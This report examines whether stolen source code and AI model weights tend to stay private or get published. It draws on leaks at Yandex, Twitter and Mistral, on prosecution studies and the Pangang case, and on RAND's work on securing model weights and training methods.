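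The only evidence of a motive is the date on the files. Security Affairs reported that the poster claimed to have obtained them in July 2022, but that all of them were dated 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. According to IT Solutions 247, many people took this as a political message. The leaker could have chosen the date deliberately, but exporting a single snapshot of a code repository can also give every file the same date. Hackread suggested that pro-Ukraine hackers might be responsible, but this was an assumption, and it fits poorly with Yandex's claim that an insider did it.

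The poster shared the files as a torrent, which lets downloaders pass files directly to others, so no single website could remove every copy. Outside researchers downloaded the code and published analyses of it, but the total number of copies is unknown. Yandex said the code differed from the version it was using. A competitor can still learn how a service works from older code, though it would be less useful for building an up-to-date copy.

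If the poster's date is right, the code stayed private for about six months after the theft. Nobody has publicly shown whether the leaker tried to sell it during that time.

### Twitter's code on GitHub

On 3 January 2023 a user called FreeSpeechEnthusiast joined GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and made a single contribution the same day. This was presumably the source code that Twitter asked GitHub to remove on 24 March. GitHub took it down that day, but it had been public for at least several months, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Quartz. TorrentFreak's *Twitter Hunts Down Github User Who Leaked Company's Source Code* puts the upload and removal on the same day, which is hard to reconcile with the account's history.

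Publication does not always alert the owner quickly. Twitter seems to have taken nearly three months to act on a copy of its code that anyone could open, while AMSC discovered Sinovel's private use of its code after about a month.

Twitter asked a federal court for a subpoena to make GitHub identify the user who posted its source code. The request describes the posting as "various excerpts" of the code, so it may not have been the whole program. The code included internal tools, which makes a current or former employee a natural suspect, but nobody has publicly proved who posted it.

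The username is the main clue to the motive. Fortune (2023) called it arguably a jibe at Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier and described himself as a free-speech absolutist. A jibe suggests a grievance against Musk, but it doesn't show what the grievance was about.

It is unclear how far the code spread. Twitter asked for the user's download and access history and for records of any forks (copies that other GitHub users make of a project), according to Tech Newsday's *GitHub removes Twitter’s source code repository after DCMA request* (2023). No public record shows how many copies the company found. Removing the original from GitHub would not have deleted copies people had already saved to their own computers.

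### Mistral's leaked model

In January 2024 a link to an unfamiliar AI model called Miqu appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan. According to VentureBeat, some users speculated that Mistral had leaked the model deliberately, since the company often released models with little explanation. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", as quoted by TechBriefly (2024).

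The customer's employee counts as an insider if they had legitimate access to the model. Unlike the other two leaks, this one included model weights. The weights were quantised, or rounded so that the model needed less memory to run. They also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy to its source. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had identified the customer.

Mensch said the leaked model was an old one that Mistral had trained from Llama 2, a model released by Meta, and had "distributed quite openly". He had an interest in playing down the leak, but distributing the model openly would also have weakened any trade secret claim. Even if the model was old, it matched or beat Mistral's best openly released model on most tasks in early tests by users, according to The Decoder.

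Copies soon reached Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In a discussion there titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one commenter wrote that Mistral seemed "to not care" and urged others to contact the company before removing anything. This was only one user's impression, but it fits Mensch's relaxed public response. Once users were testing and discussing the model, Mistral was unlikely to recover every copy.

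### Money, grievance and enthusiasm

The insiders who kept material private mostly wanted money or a better job. Karabasevic expected a six-year contract from Sinovel, and Ding wanted investors for his start-up. The stolen material gave them something to offer only while few others had it. Williams sold hacking tools to a broker that might resell them but also had reason to keep them from the public.

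The people who published seem to have had other motives: politics at Yandex, a grievance at Twitter and enthusiasm at Mistral's customer. The evidence for these motives is much weaker than the contracts, messages and payments that show what Karabasevic and Williams wanted. We can only infer the three leakers' motives from a date, a username and an adjective used by a chief executive, respectively.

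An insider with a grievance may sell stolen technology rather than publish it. Karabasevic resented AMSC's plan to bring him back to Austria, but Sinovel offered him money and the work he wanted in China. Without that offer, he might have kept the code, published it or never taken it. An angry insider who has a buyer can get both revenge and money, so the lack of a buyer may matter as much as anger in leading an insider to publish.

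Some insiders want to expose wrongdoing, and US law gives them an alternative to publishing. They are not liable under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, or if they include it in a sealed court filing. Posting the secret online would not qualify for this protection.

Two arrests in October 2026 involved people accused of helping to make government secrets public. The legal questions differ from those in trade secret cases, but the incentives are comparable. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) reports that FBI agents arrested a contractor accused of leaking national defence information to someone who repeatedly posted classified material to an online publication. A recipient who runs or writes for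 a publication wants readers, so material they cannot publish may be worth little to them. The incentives then point towards publication, even though the contractor allegedly gave the material to a recipient first.

The other defendant, James Ashbacher, had worked for a security company at an Army special operations site. Prosecutors accuse him of filming classified operations and posting the files on social media, where other users copied them and reposted them on another site, according to WBTV's *Former North Carolina military contractor accused of leaking defense secrets* (2026). If this is true, he lost control of the files once someone reposted them. Neither case has been proved.

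### Extortion and carelessness

An extortionist threatens to publish unless the owner pays. The threat works only while the material is secret, so at first the extortionist has the same interest in secrecy as the lift manufacturer. If the owner refuses, a criminal gang may publish to convince its next victim that its threats are real. An insider who plans to extort only once has no such reason to publish, but may do so out of spite. The payoff comparison can include extortion by counting the ransom as part of the value of secrecy, and the effect on later victims as part of the value of publishing.

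Carelessness is harder to explain by payoffs, because a careless person does not weigh them. WorldVue's lawyers had good reason to protect their client's spreadsheet but still presented it in open court. The Department of Justice's guide warns that an employee can end a secret's protection by accidentally revealing it at a conference or trade show. Mistral's leaker may have been careless as well as enthusiastic, and may never have considered the penalty.

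A recipient with strong reasons for secrecy can therefore still leak stolen material by accident, and the risk grows with the number of people needed to use it. Hytera's engineers passed Motorola's documents around for years, and any of them could have uploaded a file to the wrong place or taken a copy to a new job.

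## What do prosecuted cases say about how often stolen material stays private?

Prosecuted cases cannot establish how often stolen material stays private. No known study measures how often insiders or recipients publish what they take. The closest studies cover between 29 and 224 cases each, and they mostly record who stood to benefit from the theft, not whether the material later appeared online. Prosecutions are also a skewed sample of thefts, and some of the distortions overstate how often material stays private while others understate it.

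The material stolen in the Sinovel, Levandowski and Ding cases is not known to have become public. But cases picked because the material stayed private can't show how often that happens, and picking Yandex, Twitter and Mistral would give the opposite result. To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to choose thefts without regard to how they ended, follow each one for long enough, and search for public copies the same way for each.

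### What the closest studies counted

CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, collects cases of insider crime. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) analyses 48 thefts that took place in the United States, were prosecuted there, and left enough information to study. In 31% of them, the insider took software or source code.

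In 27 of the cases the insider acted mostly alone. About a third of these insiders used the material to get a new job or help a new employer, while 37% took it just in case, with no specific plans. In the other 21 cases, a leader recruited insiders for some larger purpose. About half of these involved plans to make a competing product or win over the owner's clients, 38% involved helping a new employer, and only two cases (10%) involved selling the material to a competitor. An extract from the CERT researchers' book on InformIT, a publisher's website, says they had expected insiders to steal for money but found that very few stole material to sell it.

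This is good evidence that prosecuted insiders usually want a business advantage, which gives them a reason for secrecy, but it is weaker evidence about insiders in general. CERT treats sabotage as a separate category, so an employee who posts code to hurt an employer might not count as an intellectual property thief. Moore and colleagues warn that their findings cannot be generalised "with any degree of confidence".

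*Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) examined 29 thefts that benefited an organisation outside the United States, drawn from a CERT database of more than 700 insider cases. The foreign organisation took part in 18 of the thefts or at least knew about them. In the other 11, the insider approached the organisation and had no apparent help from it. Because a case needed a foreign beneficiary to qualify, the sample would include few employees who simply posted files online, even if that were common.

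*Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a Cardozo Law Review article covering 136 cases against 187 people under the Economic Espionage Act, comes closest to using a random sample. Its cases come from a search of federal court records for charges filed between October 1996 and July 2015, not from press releases, which prosecutors save for cases they think will interest the public. The search missed at least 43 cases, 10 because two court districts could not be searched by charge and the other 33 probably because of clerical errors. If those errors were random, the sample fairly represents people charged under the act, though not people who steal trade secrets.

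The alleged beneficiary was American in 48% of these cases and Chinese in 34%. These figures reflect whom prosecutors thought the theft was for and don't establish that anyone received the material.

Other studies of the act have similar gaps. Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* examines about 124 prosecutions and lists 11 variables, including the type of secret, the purpose of the theft and the sentence, but not whether the stolen material was published. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a study in which 83.3% of suspects were insiders, so a count of all prosecutions under the act would include some thefts by outsiders.

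At least one prosecution under the act involved published material, the Windows source code that William Genovese sold. It is unclear whether an insider took that code, but a researcher who checked every prosecution would find at least this one case of publication.

Civil suits are far more common than prosecutions. Owners filed more than 1,500 trade secret suits in federal courts in 2025, a record, according to LexisNexis' *Tracking Trends in Trade Secret Litigation*. The legal scholars Dreyfuss and Lobel count 124 prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act in its first 16 years. A random sample of civil complaints would therefore be a better place to look for cases in which stolen material was published, but statistical work on these suits has concentrated on matters such as damages. Such a sample would also miss leakers whom the owner never identified.

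The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. CSIS found that 54% sought commercial technology, but 46% involved hacking, so many of the thieves were not insiders. CSIS calls the list "more anecdotal than we would like", and it excludes more than 1,200 intellectual property suits by American companies against Chinese entities. In one entry, hackers linked to Chinese intelligence reportedly used American government hacking tools for more than a year before someone leaked them. Nobody appears to have gone through the list to check whether the stolen material was published.

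None of these sources gives a count of publications:

| Source | Cases | Basis for inclusion | What it records about recipients or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 48 | Prosecuted insider thefts in the US | Purpose and recipient; use in some cases |
| Collins and colleagues | 29 | Insider thefts that benefited a foreign organisation | Recipient's role; use in some cases |
| *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* | 136 | Charges under the Economic Espionage Act | Country of the alleged beneficiary |
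| Bloomberg Law | About 124 | Prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act | Purpose of the theft; foreign government involvement |
| CSIS | 224 | Public reports of Chinese espionage | Intended recipient, in many entries |

### What zero publications would show

Even if a researcher checked a sample of thefts and found no publications, the true publication rate could be above zero, because a small sample can easily miss a rare outcome. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no publications in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. At any higher rate, a sample of that size would contain at least one publication more than 95% of the time.

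For samples larger than about 30, the bound is close to 3/n. Medical researchers use this shortcut, called the rule of three, when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. With no publications in 50 thefts, the bound is 3/50, or 6%. A bound of 1% would require 300 thefts with no publications.

The result also depends on how thoroughly the researcher searched. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If a search would find only half of published copies, perhaps because some were on obscure forums or have since disappeared, the bound for 50 thefts doubles from 6% to 12%. If it would find only one in five, the bound rises to 30%.

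It would therefore be wrong to treat CERT's 48 cases as zero publications out of 48 and report an upper bound of about 6% on the publication rate. Moore and colleagues do not say that they looked for public copies. *Missing data as data*, an article on what missing reports can reveal, compares two cities in which nobody reports a burglary. If 99% of residents answered when asked about burglary, it is probably rare, but if only 10% answered, it may not be. The theft studies apparently did not ask whether the stolen material was published.

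The cases are also not all independent. Both CERT studies draw on the programme's own collection of cases, and 12 of the 48 thefts in the first benefited a foreign government or company. Some of those 12 are probably among the 29 in the second, so combining the samples into 77 thefts would probably count some twice. Separate thefts can also share a recipient. Hytera hired three engineers from Motorola, and its decision to keep the material secret covered whatever any of them brought, so counting them as three cases would exaggerate the evidence.

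The formula also assumes that every theft had the same chance of entering the sample, but investigators' priorities change. In the Cardozo sample, people with Chinese names made up 17% of defendants before 2009 and 52% from then on. This could reflect more theft for China, more attention to it, or both. Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* says the evidence suggests that ethnic prejudice may have tainted decisions about whom to prosecute. If investigators look mainly for employees passing secrets to foreign competitors, they will mostly find thefts of that kind, and the competitors usually have good reason not to publish what they receive.

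### How prosecution selects cases

Owners discover some thefts when products based on the stolen material go on sale. Moore and colleagues describe an insider who demonstrated a slightly modified version of his former employer's software at a trade show, where his old colleagues noticed it. They also found that some owners learned of a theft when a new competitor suddenly appeared. Court records therefore underrepresent thefts in which the recipient used the material quietly, for example by running stolen code on its own servers, relative to thefts that led to visible products. As a result, the records make the use of stolen material look more common than it is.

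Undiscovered thefts matter more when estimating how often stolen material is published. Most of them probably stay private, because anyone, including the owner, could find a public copy. Leaving them out makes publication look more common than it is. So does leaving out thefts that owners suspect but keep quiet about, as AMSC did in 2010 to avoid offending Sinovel.

Exit checks bias the count in the opposite direction. In CERT's 48 cases, 56% of insiders stole material within a month of leaving, so an employer that checks its logs when someone resigns has a good chance of catching the theft. Collins and colleagues describe two insiders with one-way tickets who were caught in searches at the airport. Prosecutors may also file charges early if they fear that a suspect will flee, according to the Cardozo article. Such cases add to the number of thefts with no known publication and make use look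 rarer than it would have been without intervention, because the insider had little time to publish the material, use it or pass it on. A fairer count would include only thefts in which the insider or a recipient held the material for some minimum period, such as a year.

A search for trade secret charges can also miss published leaks if the economic-benefit element of section 1832 led prosecutors to use other laws, such as those on computer crime or copyright. It would miss the Yandex and Twitter leaks as well, because nobody is known to have been charged over either. These omissions make stolen material appear to stay private more often than it does.

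Prosecutors sometimes avoid the Economic Espionage Act even when it seems to fit. They accused Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, of sending secret blueprints to China, but charged him only with wire fraud. According to the Cardozo article, some prosecutors may have avoided espionage charges because the Justice Department has special rules for them. (Xi's blueprints turned out to be for a different device, whose patented design anyone could look up, and prosecutors dropped the case.)

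Prosecutors may be unable to reach state recipients at all. Collins and colleagues note that insiders who leave the United States can be difficult or impossible to arrest, and that stolen material is very hard to recover once abroad. Four defendants in the Cardozo sample had fled and were still wanted. A government that obtains a useful design will usually want to keep it from rival governments, so the absence of these cases from the court record probably makes private use look rarer than it is.

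A made-up example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose insiders commit 1,000 thefts and 100 of them end in publication, a true rate of 10%. The only thing that changes between the rows is how often prosecutors bring trade secret charges over a published leak:

| Share of private thefts charged | Share of published thefts charged | Cases in court | Apparent publication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
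| 10% | 1% | 90 private, 1 published | About 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 90 private, 10 published | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 90 private, 20 published | About 18% |

The first row seems closest to prosecutions under section 1832, because the statute has an economic-benefit element and anonymous leakers are hard to identify. But nobody knows the real percentages, and a larger sample would not help. With ten times as many thefts, the first row would still show about 1%, and the added precision would be misleading.

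### How the Pangang case ended

Even a long prosecution can end without establishing what happened to the material. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its charges against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three subsidiaries, a week after their trial began. The case had started 15 years earlier with the indictment of Walter Liew, a California engineer.

Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case—With Prejudice* summarises the allegations. In the early 1990s, Chinese officials prioritised producing the white pigment titanium dioxide by the chloride process that DuPont used. They enlisted Liew, who recruited DuPont employees to steal the company's secrets. Between 1998 and 2011, Liew signed contracts worth about $28 million with the Pangang companies, which used the information to design production lines in China. If the allegations are true, this was one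 of the longest-running cases in which a state-owned recipient used stolen secrets privately.

Liew and Robert Maegerle, a former DuPont employee, were convicted at an earlier trial, and Liew received 15 years in prison. Prosecutors charged the Pangang companies in 2012, but the companies' lawyers spent six years disputing whether their clients had received a valid summons, according to Quinn Emanuel (2026), which defended them. The companies also argued that they were immune from prosecution as arms of the Chinese state. An appeals court rejected versions of that argument in 2021 and 2025.

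The trial opened on 7 July 2026 and was due to last a month, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. On 13 July, after three days of proceedings, prosecutors asked to dismiss the charges with prejudice, which would bar them from bringing the charges again. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley agreed the same day.

The prosecutors' notice gave no reason for the dismissal. In Daily Journal's *DOJ's midtrial exit from Pangang case raises questions, former prosecutors say* (2026), former prosecutors called the move exceptionally rare, since the government usually finds a fatal weakness long before opening statements. One possible factor is that prosecutors disclosed FBI interview notes late, after saying that none existed. David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), called this "a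 pretty significant unforced error". But he cautioned against linking it directly to the dismissal, because the FBI's formal reports usually include the substance of an agent's rough notes. Quinn Emanuel, which was on the winning side, credits its own work in limiting the government's case before trial and cross-examining its witnesses. Sidley points to the difficulty of proving conduct that was decades old and crossed borders.

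The dismissal leaves Liew's conviction in place, but no jury decided whether the Pangang companies knew the secrets were stolen or built anything with them. The dismissal also doesn't show whether anyone published DuPont's process. An acquittal shows more than a dismissal, because it means the prosecution failed to prove its case. The Star's *Chinese chip maker cleared in US criminal case* (2024) reports that Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted the Chinese chip maker Fujian Jinhua in 2024, after a trial without a jury, because prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated data from Micron, an American competitor.

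Cases like these are hard to record in a dataset. The Cardozo study excludes companies, so it could count Liew's conviction but not the dismissal of Pangang's charges. CSIS lists the episode as an attempt by both Pangang and Liew to steal DuPont's secrets, which understates what Liew did and assumes that Pangang was guilty. A researcher would be relying on an indictment that prosecutors abandoned to record that Pangang used the secrets, or on an unexplained dismissal to record that it didn't.

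## Would stolen model weights also stay private?

Stolen weights would probably stay private if a company or government obtained them and could run them, because publishing them would give away the advantage. But an insider acting alone has more reason to publish weights than a turbine's source code. A stranger who downloads weights can start using the model almost at once, and nobody can recall the file after others have copied it. These are forecasts, because no insider is known to have stolen a frontier model's weights (a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time).

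### No known case as of December 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No insider is known to have been prosecuted over a frontier model's weights in the following year either. A theft could still have happened if the owner didn't notice it or kept quiet about it, as AMSC did when it first suspected Sinovel.

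The American criminal cases at AI companies concern material other than model weights. Ding took documents about data centres, and prosecutors charged Alfozan with trying to intercept conversations. In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers on charges that include conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies and sending confidential data to Iran, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Google's secrets concerned the Tensor processor in its Pixel phones, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reported.

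The closest known case is the 2024 leak of Mistral's model, which did include weights. But Mistral says it had already distributed that model quite openly, which may be why the safety report does not count the leak as a theft.

### How weights compare with other AI assets

An insider at an AI company might take infrastructure documents, which describe the machines, or training code, which is the source code used to train a model. They might also take training methods, which are techniques that improve a model or make it cheaper to train. A method can be in a document, in code or only in an engineer's head. Training produces the model's weights.

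Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, examine how such methods leak. They consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways in which someone could obtain a company's methods. Several of the properties they consider, such as size, visibility from outside and shelf life, are also useful for comparing methods with the other assets:

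| | Infrastructure documents | Training code | Training methods | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | Up to thousands of pages | Often fits on a laptop | From one sentence to a large body of code | Tens of gigabytes to terabytes |
| **What else a recipient needs** | Chips, software, engineers and money to build the system | Data, chips and engineers | Data, chips and engineers | Chips and software to run the model |
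| **Loss of value** | As the owner's hardware changes | As methods improve | In weeks or years | As better models appear |
| **Recognising use** | Difficult | Possible by comparing code | Often very difficult | Possible if outsiders can question the model |
| **Publishing** | Easy, but few readers could build the system | Easy, but few could afford a large training run | Easy, and useful to other developers | A large file, but useful to anyone with the hardware |

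Stolen weights differ most from other stolen secrets in what else the recipient needs to use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a frontier model's weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent. Ding's documents required even more, and the experts at his trial disagreed about whether anyone could have rebuilt Google's system from them.

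A method can be worth more than model weights in the long run, because a developer can apply it to each new model. The RAND report gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole it before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

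Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A company can keep weights on a few servers, but its engineers have to discuss their methods to use them, and some of the most valuable methods are short enough to give away in a casual conversation. Participants in the RAND workshop gave the attention mechanism behind modern language models as an example. This may partly explain why the known cases involve documents and code. An AI company has to give employees access to most of the files they work with, but it can run a model while giving very few of them a copy of its weights.

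### The size of a model and the chips it needs

Mistral's openly released Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters, or weights, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review of language models. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, so the file is about 94 gigabytes. That is roughly twice the size of the Yandex leak and would fit on an ordinary portable drive.

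Running the model quickly requires chips with enough memory to hold all the weights. Mixtral needs two GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Rounding the weights to four bits each lets the model fit on one but somewhat reduces its quality.

Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token, or piece of text, to only a few of its sub-networks, called experts. It therefore uses only about 13 billion of its weights for each token. This reduces the calculation needed but not the memory, because the next token may go to different experts. According to the review, these models are also harder to serve to users than ordinary ones, partly because the operator has to stop any one expert from becoming a bottleneck.

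Mixtral is old and small by current standards. AI companies seldom publish the size of their closed models, so the larger model in this table is hypothetical:

| Model | Bits per weight | File size | 80-gigabyte GPUs needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 16 | 94 GB | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4 | 23.5 GB | 1 |
| One trillion parameters | 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 |
| One trillion parameters | 4 | 500 GB | 7 |

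The real requirement is somewhat higher because a model also needs working memory. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips, but a small company can rent seven or 25 GPUs. Ding's tiny start-up might have been able to run a stolen model, even though it could not have built Google's data centres.

A two-terabyte file is harder to copy unnoticed than the PDFs that Ding uploaded. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly find that large, complex methods are inherently harder to steal than methods one person can memorise.

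### How quickly the advantage fades

Stolen weights keep working, but they lose value as competitors catch up. According to an estimate cited in the RAND report, the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a competitor could spend $12.5 million to match a model that took $100 million of computing to train two years earlier, so the stolen weights would by then save their recipient much less.

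Hytera's code stayed useful much longer because two-way radios change slowly. Ten-year-old code can still run a radio that people will buy, but customers who can get a newer AI model have little reason to pay for one that is several years old.

A holder has less to lose by publishing or reselling weights once better models are available, just as the holders of the Coruna iPhone kit did once Apple had fixed the flaws it used. So stolen weights might stay private for a year or two and then spread. By then the leak would harm the owner less, though an old model could still help people who want one without safeguards.

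### Whether the owner would recognise its model

If a company sold access to a stolen model, the owner could ask that model and the original the same questions. Two copies of the same weights should give nearly identical answers under the same settings, including the same odd mistakes. These mistakes would be like the shared bugs in Hytera's radios, but the owner could look for them without suing first.

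Comparing two models' answers would not settle whether one was stolen from the other. Further training changes how a model answers, and a separate model trained on the outputs of the owner's model might resemble it without any theft of weights. The owner might need a court order to compare the weights, and could struggle to get one that a foreign company would obey.

If a recipient used the model only internally, the owner would have no outputs to compare with its own model's. An intelligence agency could run a stolen model this way for years. The first sign might come from someone who worked at the agency, or from another theft.

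Stolen methods are even harder to recognise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some leave "no obvious signature". Others are easy to see from outside. For example, training a model to reason at length before it answers became an obvious idea to competitors once people could use such models. A competitor that adopted it soon afterwards might have stolen the details or might have just tried the product.

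### Why a company or state would keep the weights private

Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A company with stolen weights could avoid most of that cost and sell the model's services, or use the model to write its own software. Publishing the weights would let every competitor do the same. Like the lift manufacturer, the company would gain more by keeping what was stolen private, but with much more money at stake.

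The company could also study the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create or improve them. Running the model would give the company a temporary advantage, and what it learned might give it a longer one, but it would lose both by publishing.

A state that stole model weights would have similar reasons to keep them private. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, forecasts that a country's adversaries could erase years of its technological lead by stealing weights. An adversary that published stolen weights would share that gain with its own rivals. It would also alert the victim, which could investigate the theft and look for other stolen material.

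The hardware requirement strengthens this case somewhat. The organisations best able to use a very large model are those with many chips, and they tend to be companies and governments with competitors. They would also have the staff to run it without outside help.

An insider without the chips to run the weights can sell them instead. A buyer would probably pay far more for a frontier model that few others had, so the seller would want to limit how many people got it. But a broker could sell the same file to several customers, as Operation Zero appears to have done with Williams's tools.

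### Why someone might publish them anyway

Sinovel needed Karabasevic to adapt AMSC's code, and Hytera hired engineers from Motorola. But people can run a model without help from those who trained it, so a published model would be useful to many more people than a published turbine program. That would make it more appealing to a leaker who wants attention, wants to hurt the company or believes that everyone should have the technology.

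Publication would also do more damage. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could strip out a model's safeguards and redistribute it "at scale". The safety report similarly predicts that stolen closed weights would carry risks like those of openly released ones, potentially with none of the mitigations, because thieves don't face the commercial, legal and reputational pressures that legitimate developers do. Neither source shows that thieves would usually publish, since a criminal gang could remove the safeguards and keep the model for itself.

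Few people own enough GPUs to run a trillion-parameter model at home, which would limit the immediate effect of a leak. But a few unscrupulous hosting companies could offer the model to everyone else, and volunteers could make smaller versions, as they often do with openly released models.

A recipient might also want the weights published for strategic reasons. A country whose AI companies were far behind might decide it would gain more by destroying a rival's main source of revenue than by using the model in secret. A company that sells chips or cloud computing might gain from a powerful free model, because people would need hardware to run it. No one is known to have published stolen weights for either reason.

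Even if every recipient wanted secrecy, each extra holder would make a leak more likely. If n holders each have an independent chance q of leaking the file in a given year, the chance that it stays private for t years is (1 − q)ⁿᵗ. Suppose ten organisations hold it and each has a 2% chance of leaking it per year. The chance that it stays private is about 82% after one year and 55% after three. With a single holder, it would still be about 94% after three years. (The figures are made up, and holders who use the same contractor or get hacked by the same group are not independent.)

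The same formula applies to any stolen file, but one complete leak matters more for weights. Anyone who obtained AMSC's source code would still have needed a compatible turbine and someone who understood the code, whereas anyone who obtains leaked weights needs only suitable software and some rented chips to use them.

The type of asset therefore matters most when the insider acts alone. An angry engineer with no buyer would probably be more tempted to publish a frontier model than anything else the employer has. A company that obtains stolen code or weights in order to compete has strong reasons to keep both private, but more people there might leak them against its wishes.

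### Releasing a new model built with stolen methods

A recipient might also use stolen methods to train its own model and then publish that model's weights, though no documented case of this is known.

A company might do this to attract developers, build a reputation or undercut rivals that charge for access. It could give away the finished model but keep the stolen method to help build the next one. The method would then still be in private use, even though anyone could download the model. If the company also described the method in a technical paper, perhaps as its own invention, it would have published the secret too.

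Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a release from honest progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how better methods can make up for a shortage of hardware, and they do not suggest that it stole those methods. DeepSeek reportedly matched leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. Its reported training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final run and left out earlier research, while analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A low reported cost is therefore weak evidence of theft, since it may reflect better methods or leave out much of the work.

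A recipient could similarly run the stolen model privately, train a new model on its answers, and publish only the new one. The original weights would stay private, but some of the stolen model's capabilities would become public through the new model. There is no known documented case of this either.

### Distillation, which needs no insider

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities but has its own weights. Developers often legitimately distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

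In a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, the companies broke the American firms' terms of use and gained access partly through a grey market of intermediaries. The advisory's summary describes people getting answers from the models as customers do and mentions no insiders.

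Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. The discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the lists, but it does not undermine the general finding, which fits what the American companies had already reported. Anthropic said that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations of this kind and said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

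DeepSeek published the weights of both R1 and V3. If the agencies are right, it has already taken a competitor's capabilities without permission and released a model built partly with them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, complained in April 2026 that such campaigns let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

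This weakens the assumption that a competitor always wants to keep what it has taken to itself. DeepSeek evidently thought it could gain from an open release. But it released a model it had trained itself, not Claude's or GPT's weights. Publishing a competitor's weights would carry much greater legal risk, and the company would find it far harder to explain them as its own work.

Distillation may also make stealing weights less attractive, since a company that can get much of what it wants by asking the model questions has less reason to recruit an insider. But the owner can block accounts or alter the answers, and the distilled copy may be weak in areas that nobody asked about. If owners become better at stopping distillation, the weights will become more valuable to these companies.

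### What RAND and the AI companies say about insiders

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation because they combine its investment in data, algorithms and computing power. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack them. A summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes potential thieves ranging from opportunistic criminals looking for money to well-funded state operations.

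The RAND report sets out five security levels. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the first level stops amateurs, the third is meant to stop insiders and cybercrime syndicates, and the fifth is for a company that a state has made a top target. The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still have weights on their laptops, though this is becoming less common. RAND's second level already requires a company to keep weights only on servers.

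These levels do not fully separate insiders from states, because a state can recruit or plant an employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address this in their levels for protecting methods. At the fourth level, strict divisions between projects should keep any one insider from getting a complete set of a company's methods. At the fifth, people working on the most sensitive methods would need something like a government security clearance. The experts they consulted overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human spying are among the main risks to methods, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worth the lost productivity.

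In a newsletter, RAND recommended immediate steps to protect weights, including giving fewer people access, setting up programmes to detect insider threats and hiring outsiders to test the defences. Limiting access also makes it riskier for an insider to publish the weights, because it leaves fewer suspects, as it did at AMSC's Klagenfurt office.

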